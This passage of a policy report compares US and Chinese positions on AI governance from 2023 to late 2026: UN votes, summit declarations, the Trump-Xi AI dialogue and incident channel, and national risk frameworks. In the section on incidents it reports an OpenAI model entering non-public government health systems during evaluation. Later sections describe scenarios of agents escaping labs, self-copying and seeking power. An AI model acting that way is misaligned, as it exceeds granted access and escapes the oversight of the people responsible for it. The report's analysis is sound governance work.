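The American speech on military AI did not address the nuclear text. The Arms Control Association attributes both votes to the same outlook, citing Trump's aim of winning a "race" for global dominance in AI, but that is probably only part of the reason. Britain and France also voted against the nuclear text, although neither opposed the resolution on military AI nor abstained on it, and both had joined the 2022 American commitment on human control. Their votes suggest that the nuclear text raised a difficulty for nuclear powers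 unrelated to Trump's views on regulation.

The American no vote is compatible with the Lima statement, but it gave other governments reason to wonder whether the United States still held to the principle that Biden affirmed. The Assembly's demand includes that principle. A government that wanted to repeat the principle could have abstained, or voted yes and explained that it read the rest narrowly.

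China's abstention is easier to reconcile with Lima, because China did not reject the text. But it passed up a chance to repeat to all other governments the promise it had made to the United States. China is secretive about its nuclear forces, which may have made it cautious about any text on command systems.

Resolution 80/23 may matter more for the discussion it starts than for what it demands. RSIS considers it a key platform for further talks on the role of humans in nuclear command systems. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, is more doubtful, citing rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Talks that no nuclear-armed state supports are unlikely to change how those states use AI.

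### Three decisions in February 2026

Within about two weeks in February 2026, the Trump administration declined one text on AI, voted against another and endorsed a third.

The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February. Dawn reports that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the outcome document at the time. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs now lists 45 endorsers. Neither the United States nor China is among them, though at least one of the two had supported every earlier REAIM document, according to RSIS (2026).

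REAIM (2026) opens by recognizing that military AI can protect civilians and help armies comply with the law, before turning to its risks. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training, all of which an army could follow without giving up any system. It also encourages states to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security".

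In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) reports for Reuters that some delegates said tensions between the United States and its European allies had made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. This helps explain why so few countries signed, but not why China refused. It also doesn't resolve the inconsistency in the American position. Three months earlier, the United States had said it preferred to discuss military AI outside the UN, as REAIM does.

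The vote on the scientific panel's members followed on 12 February, and only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against them. China voted in favor, as did Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia, according to WTOP, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States complained that the UN was overstepping its role, although the panel's task is only to summarize research.

The New Delhi summit ran from 16 to 20 February. Governments published its declaration on 21 February, a day later than expected, and this time both the United States and China had endorsed it, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The first list of endorsers had 86 countries and two international organizations. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on an Indian government portal, gives a later total of 91.

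The declaration was easy to accept. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists its themes, including wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills, and secure and trusted systems. The governments also referred to respect for national sovereignty, which the American delegate had accused the UN of violating in November. On risk, they said that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" is the foundation of public trust and economic benefits. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities.

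*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* describes the New Delhi meeting as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI. The United States and China endorsed the same summit text for the first time since Bletchley, but this one was mainly about development, whereas the Bletchley text warned of catastrophe.

### The dialogue and the votes of autumn 2026

The Assembly had scheduled the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance for Geneva in July 2026. The meeting was to end with a summary by the two co-chairs rather than a negotiated declaration, so neither the United States nor China had to accept or refuse a common text.

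In November, Russia asked the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, to approve a resolution supporting the panel and the dialogue. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported 42 abstentions.

The United States objected that the draft favored particular technologies and approaches. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, acknowledged that other states had accused the drafters of overemphasizing open-source technology, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary and creating parallel negotiations. He said Russia had removed the most contentious passages. In the remaining text, governments would affirm the UN's central coordinating role and support technology transfer and "digital sovereignty".

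Unlike in February, many countries sided with the United States. The European Union thought the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence another UN process in advance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural. The published totals do not show how China voted, though the draft's emphasis on the UN and on poorer countries is close to Chinese policy. The plenary was due to consider the text in December.

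Support for action on autonomous weapons also remained broad. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the number of votes in favor in autumn 2026, but that total again does not show where the United States and China stood. In November, members of the weapons treaty agreed in Geneva to hold more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia had weakened the agreement. The agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. Because the treaty's members decide by consensus, both the United States and China must have been willing to let it pass.

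### The record from 2023 to February 2026

For UN texts that went through both rounds, the table gives the date of the First Committee vote, except for the nuclear resolution.

| Text | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | November 2023 | Yes | Abstained |
| Seoul AI summit, ministerial statement | May 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
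| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | November 2024 | Yes | Abstained |
| UN resolution on military AI | November 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Paris AI summit statement | February 2025 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| UN resolution creating the panel and dialogue | August 2025 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons | November 2025 | No | Abstained |
| UN resolution on military AI | November 2025 | No | Yes |
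| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | December 2025 | No | Abstained |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN appointment of the panel's members | February 2026 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

### Administration, subject or sponsor

The change of administration explains most of the American refusals. The United States accepted all five of the texts in the table that it considered under Biden, and two of the eight it considered under Trump. The resolution on military AI is the clearest comparison, because its sponsors and subject were the same in 2024 and 2025 and the main addition was a short meeting. The reversal on autonomous weapons is weaker evidence, because that text had become more demanding.

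The Trump administration did endorse the New Delhi Declaration, nine days after voting against the UN panel. Both texts support cooperation on AI, but the panel is a permanent UN body that reports yearly, while the declaration gave no international organization any power over AI. The administration seems to have objected to institutions more than to statements about risk. Its refusal of the REAIM document at A Coruña does not fit this explanation well, because that document was voluntary and created no UN body.

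China's record changed less than that of the United States. China abstained on autonomous weapons every year and supported nearly every UN text on civilian AI. It was most selective about texts from invited groups of states, endorsing those from Paris and New Delhi but not those from Seoul and A Coruña. The forum and the exact wording seem to have mattered more than the sponsor, since China voted for the Dutch and South Korean resolution at the UN in 2024, two months after declining the document from the REAIM summit in Seoul.

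The United States and China both declined to support three texts, on autonomous weapons in 2025, nuclear command, and responsible military AI at A Coruña. Subject matter best explains this, since all three concern armed forces. A different American president might have signed the A Coruña text, as Biden's government had signed the one from Seoul. The British and French votes on nuclear command suggest that a change of president would have made less difference to the American position on that text.

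## The dialogue, the incident channel and the three summits of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. In Washington they gave the talks a name and agreed to set up an incident channel, through which each government could warn the other of serious AI incidents. Both governments published these results in nearly the same words. After Shenzhen, Trump and his treasury secretary described two more understandings, on "minimum guardrails" and on human involvement in military decisions, but the Chinese account of that meeting contains neither.

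### Beijing: one agreement, two descriptions

On 14 May, while the delegations were still meeting in Beijing, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two sides were discussing AI guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He said they would set up a protocol of best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from hostile non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal hackers. He also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States stay ahead of China in AI, and said Beijing wanted to talk because of the American lead.

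The Chinese foreign ministry described the outcome differently. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun, responding to a question at the daily briefing on 19 May, said that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo said that the two leading AI powers should promote the technology's development and improve its governance. He did not name a risk or mention a protocol.

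As after Woodside in 2023, the two accounts agree only that the governments would keep talking. The passages on AI that the two governments published in September do not mention Bessent's protocol.

After the Beijing agreement but before the September summit, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* still described the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments.

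According to the newsletter aisafetychina, a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy had already called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She preferred narrow projects, such as exchanges on evaluating AI safety, exercises simulating emergencies, work on shared terminology, and a way to communicate about AI incidents. One of her reasons was that a government might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. An incident channel therefore had support among Chinese experts as well as in Washington.

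### The first exchange took place in the trade talks

Chinese and US officials discussed AI during the eighth round of economic and trade talks, held in the United States on the weekend before Xi's state visit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong called this the two sides' first AI dialogue under the economic and trade mechanism. The round also covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment.

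The word "first" is accurate only with its qualifier, since officials from both countries had met in Geneva in 2024. He said nothing about the content of the AI exchange, but the American side was more forthcoming. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating a channel for incidents.

Holding the exchange within the trade talks put economic officials in charge, instead of the diplomats and security officials who had led the Geneva talks. Asia Society points out that the Geneva talks and the State Department post held by one of their American leaders both ended with the change of administration. The trade talks, by contrast, had already reached their eighth round, and other officials cannot easily ignore a treasury secretary who travels with the president.

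The arrangement also has drawbacks. Trade negotiations already cover tariffs and technology restrictions, so either government could ask for a commercial concession in return for a step on safety, or stop talking about AI if the trade talks went badly. Treasury and commerce officials do not command armed forces, and would need help from other agencies to judge whether a model is dangerous.

### The Washington texts side by side

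The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late in the evening of 25 September. The Chinese government published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the AI passages from both.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
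| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two texts match so closely that negotiators almost certainly agreed on an English version, which each government then adjusted. Both refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments count the September talks as part of the dialogue. Because of the slight difference between "by" and "in", a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American version.

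Chinese media gave the result plenty of attention. Xinhua issued an urgent bulletin, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), which covers China's list of eight points of agreement from the visit, has the incident channel in its headline. By contrast, the main Chinese readout after Lima left out the presidents' discussion of AI risk. Beijing was evidently more willing in 2026 to tell the Chinese public that it was discussing the dangers of AI with the United States.

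The summit also produced a plan for a memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication and crisis prevention. The Chinese foreign ministry announced it, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that treats the memorandum as separate from the AI channel. If one country's autonomous drone strayed into the other's airspace, officials could plausibly use either line, and they would need to know in advance which one to watch.

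The Associated Press found no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the AP that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That description fits the AI results, which are arrangements for talks and include no promise about what either country will do with its models.

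### A name that only Washington uses

The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports the same claim, and Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports it as fact.

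Even the Chinese government's text announcing the dialogue uses "AI" throughout, despite the supposed agreement. Chinese officials still used the old term when describing the Shenzhen meeting two months later. Xi may have let the point pass out of politeness, or accepted the new term only for use in English with Americans. Either way, the White House reported an agreement that Chinese texts do not reflect, which is a reason for caution about other agreements that only American officials have described.

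The term "superintelligence" could also cause confusion in practice, because researchers usually reserve it for a hypothetical system far more capable than any person. A Chinese official who knew only that meaning might think an "SI incident" could not involve any existing model. The two texts are otherwise so similar that they probably cover the same technology, but the published passages do not define it.

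### What counts as an incident

The same passages do not define "incident" either. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said each government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents qualify, or what either side should do after an alert.

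A useful warning would have to pass through several hands:

1. A developer notices that its model has done something dangerous and tells its own government.
2. Officials decide whether the event is serious enough to report abroad.
3. They send a message, which someone in the other capital must be on duty to receive.
4. The second government decides whether to believe the message and how to respond.

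An incident disclosed by OpenAI illustrates the difficulty at the second step. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. There are two reasonable readings of whether the channel covers such an incident. If it is only for incidents that threaten the other country, the United States would have had no reason to tell China about this one. If it is for any incident in which a model enters a government's computers without permission, a warning would have been appropriate, because the same model might have entered a Chinese system.

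It is also unclear which models each government is responsible for. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that anyone can download, and criminals in a third country modify it to attack American hospitals. By Bessent's description, China might have to warn the United States because the model is Chinese. But the Chinese government might not know about the attack, and the developer could not stop it.

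The fourth step may be the hardest. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond. According to EconoTimes, one government could therefore misread a technical failure as an attack. For instance, an experimental software agent might escape from a laboratory and start probing the computers of a foreign power company. A quick message could prevent retaliation, but a government that had launched a cyberattack could send the same message, so the recipient would want evidence that the incident was an accident.

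Governments also have reasons to stay silent. A warning reveals that a domestic company lost control of a system, and a rival may learn from it which weakness to exploit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, though he thought distrust could slow even those.

Berkowitz notes that some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Washington and Moscow opened that direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages passed between them. The comparison helps explain the need for speed, but an AI emergency can be harder to recognize than a missile launch, because experts can disagree for weeks about whether a model's behavior was dangerous.

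In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a less dramatic model, a standing dialogue informed by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from the two countries meet to discuss safety at sea. In their view, such talks last when officials meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and see some practical or strategic value in attending. The September texts meet the first condition only in part, because they set a deadline for one more exchange but no schedule after it.

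Others want the governments to go further. The analyst Paul Triolo has proposed a crisis mechanism in which the two governments would define "red lines" for AI in cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation, among other fields. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would aim for agreements that limit China's development of AI and, to a lesser extent, American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both goals too ambitious for the next phase, and McGuire's in particular too much like arms control. The Washington outcome contains neither red lines nor limits, so it is closer to what MacCarthy and Schonander expected than to what Triolo or McGuire proposed.

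### Talking without joint rules

Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Trump entered the summit on 24 September saying that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Xi's remarks do not support Trump's claim that China agreed. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that at the White House the same day, Xi called for safeguards and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs.

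The administration remained wary of joint governance after announcing the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned against global governance of AI. Guo responded for the Chinese foreign ministry on 28 September. He defended the UN's role and offered to continue the talks. The next day Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

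These statements are compatible with the September texts if the dialogue is only a place to exchange views and warnings. Neither text commits the governments to write rules together. Guo's answer suggests that Beijing did not make the talks conditional on American support for the UN.

Bessent's plans for the dialogue are harder to reconcile with Trump's position. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he announced its launch. In the same speech, at a New York gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November, he said that Trump had directed the talks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He said they would cover how to assess advanced models before companies release them and how to maintain human oversight. The Chinese summary of the dialogue lists neither topic.

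Officials can compare testing methods without joint governance, but an agreement to require certain tests before release would be the kind of joint rule that Trump rejected on 29 September. Bessent presented the dialogue as a way to manage shared risks and misunderstandings, and acknowledged that American and Chinese interests might diverge.

### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

Trump described the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November more positively. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC in an interview that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" on superintelligence. He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The article appears to be a translation, because the outlet is a news aggregator and converts its dollar figures into yen, so Trump's exact words may have differed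 slightly.

Eight weeks earlier, Trump had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. The change was limited, however, because he gave his APEC speech against regulation on the same day as the interview. A guardrail could mean a law, a company's voluntary safety test or the incident channel itself, so he could support guardrails and reject regulation without clearly contradicting himself.

The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The readout does not mention guardrails, the dialogue or the channel, and includes no remark by Trump on AI.

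Chinese officials also attributed that sentence, about keeping AI under human control, to Xi alone. Elsewhere in the readout they wrote that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so they distinguished between what Xi proposed and what both presidents accepted. The two countries' accounts are compatible, since a president who wants human control presumably also wants some guardrails, but they do not confirm the same agreement.

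### Humans in military decisions

Bessent made a more specific claim on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an agreement on military AI and counted it among the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. In the interview he gave three versions of it:

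- Humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

The versions differ greatly in scope. Suppose a general approves an air campaign in the morning, and autonomous drones then choose and attack targets all day without further human approval. The general's approval satisfies the third version, because a human was involved in launching the operation. The drones' choice of each target violates the first version. Compliance with the second depends on whether a single strike is a "major" action.

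Taken literally, the first version would also rule out some defensive weapons already in service, such as warship guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would react too slowly. The presidents are unlikely to have agreed to give those up in a short conversation, so one of the narrower versions is probably closer to what they discussed.

"Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers both a person who switches a system on and one who approves a target that software has recommended. Bessent's wording is consistent with the American objection to "human control" in the 2019 talks on autonomous weapons, while Xi continued to speak of control.

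Even the narrowest version would go well beyond the Lima statement if both governments confirmed it. But the evidence for it is much weaker than the matching readouts after Lima. It comes from a treasury secretary, who has no authority over the armed forces and was speaking on television a day later. The Chinese readout does not mention military decisions.

There are some reasons to believe Bessent. China has called for human control of weapons since at least 2021, so Xi would have found it easy to agree in conversation. Bessent also dismissed the objection that the two countries are rivals, saying competition had nothing to do with the understanding. Yet in the same interview he warned of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks and called the American lead in AI the best defense against them.

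The White House's claim about "super intelligence" is a useful precedent, since the Chinese texts did not confirm it either. The presidents probably discussed keeping humans in military decisions, but the public record does not show that they agreed on a rule.

### The declaration with Russia

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, in Shenzhen on 19 November. The three issued a short declaration, which Xinhua published in full in *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). None of the declaration's four points mentions AI. They concern UN reform, refined petroleum supplies, the limits of international criminal courts, and nuclear war.

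In the fourth point, the presidents reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and say their countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The point does not include the Lima sentence on human control, though it would have fitted there. According to aisafetychina, Sun Chenghao, another scholar at the Tsinghua center, had proposed in May that the principle of human control be extended to other nuclear powers.

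The omission does not cancel the Lima statement, and the three presidents may have kept to subjects their aides could agree on quickly. Officials could still raise AI in the nuclear dialogue, but the declaration does not require them to, and it sets no date for the talks.

The text was one of the few results of the trip. *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that China and Russia announced it, and that Trump had few tangible victories in his three days in Asia. *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (Ordoñez, 2026) reports that he offered little beyond the joint statement at a White House press conference the next day.

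### The November talks and the meeting in Miami

According to EconoTimes, the governments had still not announced a date for the next exchange on AI by 17 November, with less than two weeks of the month left. Neither the Chinese readout of 19 November nor Bessent's reported remarks the next day mention the exchange. No public report appears to confirm that it took place or that the incident channel is operating. Officials may have met without announcing it. The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen could perhaps count as an exchange of views, but neither government seems to have described it that way.

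The trade arrangements from the same series of summits have moved faster. The new trade council held its first meeting on 13 November, and officials are identifying goods for tariff cuts worth about $30 billion on each side, according to BigGo Finance. The difference may reflect priorities, or only that both countries have long experience negotiating tariffs and almost none reporting AI incidents to each other.

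Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit at Trump's golf club near Miami. The only topics AsiaOne names for that meeting are the tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce that expires in January. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view". The presidents could still use the meeting to open the incident channel or set a date for the dialogue. A dispute over the truce could also delay the AI talks, because they began as part of the trade negotiations.

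### What both sides confirm and what one side reports

| Result | Same words? | Specific act? | Body, channel or date? | Visible compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI, Beijing | Only in general terms | Yes: hold talks | Talks, but no date | Yes: officials met in September |
| Protocol on non-state actors, Beijing | No: American account only | Yes: write down best practices | A protocol, but no date | Only if the governments publish it |
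| Dialogue, Washington | Yes, apart from "SI" and "AI" | Yes: meet again | Yes: a named dialogue and a November deadline | Yes, if they announce meetings |
| Incident channel, Washington | Yes, apart from "SI" and "AI" | Yes: set it up | Yes: a channel, but no opening date | Partly: its existence, not its messages |
| "Super intelligence" as the agreed term | No: American account only | Yes: use the term | No | Yes: Chinese texts still use "AI" |
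| "Minimum guardrails", Shenzhen | No: American account only | No | No | No |
| Humans in military decisions, Shenzhen | No: American account only | Yes in principle, but the scope is unclear | No | No |
| AI "under human control", Shenzhen | No: Chinese account only | No | No | No |
| Declaration with Russia, Shenzhen | Yes, but nothing on AI | Yes: hold talks on nuclear risks | A dialogue, but no date | Yes, if they announce meetings |

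The dialogue and the channel do better on these tests than the Lima statement, because the two governments have promised to build something new and each has said so in its own official text. The promise is modest, however, because the published passages require them to set up the channel but do not require either government to send a warning through it.

The military understanding would matter more than either if it were firm, because it might restrict how armed forces use AI in a war. The simplest way to make it firmer would be for both governments to publish the same sentence, as they did in Lima. They would then have to choose between the words "involved" and "control", and between "any" decision and "major" ones.

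## Which risks each government names in its own policy documents

The United States and China name many of the same dangers in their own policy documents, though they did not negotiate the wording with each other. Both list AI that helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon, AI that attacks computer networks, and AI that fails in ordinary use. Chinese documents now describe loss of control more explicitly than US federal documents do, although Chinese officials treated the subject as academic at the Geneva talks in 2024. The two governments differ most over political content. For the most extreme risks, both rely on advice or voluntary promises, and neither has a national law that imposes detailed duties on developers.

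### China's list of risks

China's fullest list of AI risks is in the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee, TC260, produces it with companies and research institutes, under the guidance of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The committee has published three editions, one each September since 2024.

The first edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework was meant to put President Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) by SESEC, a European standards office in China. That edition divided risks into faults within AI systems and dangers in how people use them. In 2025 the committee, TC260, added a third group for effects on society, including lost jobs and pressure on energy supplies. It also introduced five risk levels, from "low" to "extremely serious",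 according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

The second edition covers nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025) highlight the catastrophic ones in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment. The drafters warn that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and they propose keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data. To guard against loss of control, they recommend that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers build in "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

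The drafters also discuss models that anyone can download and modify, which Chinese companies release in large numbers. They warn that criminals could use such models to train malicious ones. But the only countermeasure they propose is to better assess how flaws spread from one model to the next, and Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying.

TC260 released the third edition of its framework on 14 September 2026, ten days before Xi's summit with Trump in Washington, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and it describes a leap in the automation and scale of cyberattacks. It also says that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. An appendix covers agents,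 AI systems that plan and act over many steps. The framework still calls promoting innovation the "first priority".

Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported earlier that month that the internet regulator had recently flagged two of these dangers: loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology.

### What Washington has published

The United States has no single equivalent. The closest is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. It is voluntary and mostly covers general qualities of AI systems, such as reliability and transparency. In 2024 NIST added a guide to generative AI that lists twelve risks, including easier access to information about chemical and biological weapons.

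*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the Trump White House in 2025, has American dominance in AI as its main aim. It also acknowledges that the most powerful models may create new national security risks, especially from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

The plan gives much of the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department created the center in June 2025 by renaming and redirecting the AI Safety Institute, which Gina Raimondo had announced at Bletchley, and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" favors risks that testers can measure today, such as a model finding flaws in software, over risks that are much harder to show in advance, such as a future model resisting being shut down.

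CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers and examines Chinese models as a possible threat. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, and that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives more often.

The newest federal text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies accepted four layers of oversight, and the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

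As reporters describe them, these terms cover how companies should check themselves, not which dangers they should look for. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor could confirm that a company has followed its own procedures even if those procedures ignore biological weapons. Whether audits cover such dangers therefore depends largely on the minimum standards for internal controls, which Reuters reports are due by 31 January 2027.

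### Seven risks compared

| Risk | China | United States | What national rules ask of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Named in detail: terrorists could learn to make weapons | Named in detail: a main subject of CAISI's work | China: advice to exclude sensitive training data. US: voluntary testing |
| Cyberattack | Named: automated attacks on a large scale | Named in detail: a main subject of CAISI's work | China: mostly advice. US: voluntary testing |
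| Loss of control | Named in detail: self-copying, self-improvement, competition with humans | Named indirectly: research on controlling and understanding AI | China: advice to test models and build in shutdown mechanisms. US: no specific duty |
| Unreliable systems | Named, with technical standards for testing | Named and defined by NIST | China: standards. US: voluntary guidance |
| Military use | Discussed in arms control papers, not as a main subject of the framework | Mostly presented as an advantage | No general duty in either country |
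| Content and political stability | The main concern of binding rules | Concern about political bias and foreign propaganda | China: registration, assessments and labels. US: conditions on federal purchases |
| Jobs | Named: falling demand for traditional labor | Named as a subject for research and retraining | None |

The two governments' concerns are most alike on biological and chemical misuse. Officials in both countries describe a model giving a small group knowledge that only specialists used to have, and both propose something a developer could do about it. Chinese scholars express the same worry outside official documents. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University report, lists biosecurity and the use of AI by terrorists among the risks that the two countries share.

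China's official white paper on arms control doesn't go as far as the framework. It mentions the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, but not the other ways AI could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. This may be because diplomats drafted the white paper for foreign governments, while technical experts who work with developers wrote the framework.

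#### Loss of control

The second Chinese framework describes loss of control over AI. In a passage quoted in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, obtains outside resources, copies itself and becomes self-aware. It might then seek power and compete with humans for control. Many researchers would leave out self-awareness, since a system could resist its operators without being conscious. But the passage clearly describes an AI system acting against human wishes, not just a criminal misusing one.

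The American plan describes the risks more cautiously and does not describe a model escaping from its operators. It proposes research on AI control and on how models work, largely because the armed forces and others cannot rely on systems they cannot predict. A reader of only the two governments' main published texts might conclude that Beijing was more worried than Washington.

According to AI Safety in China, a major think tank affiliated with the Chinese state acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Sheehan and Singer also judge that China gives development more weight than risk, in both rhetoric and practice. The framework shows that Chinese experts take the danger seriously enough to write it down, but not that the leadership would slow down a laboratory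 because of that danger.

American states have gone further than the federal government. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a model that evades its developer's control counts as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulators, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. Depending on its final wording, the framework could remove the most specific American rules on loss of control.

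#### Soldiers, speech and work

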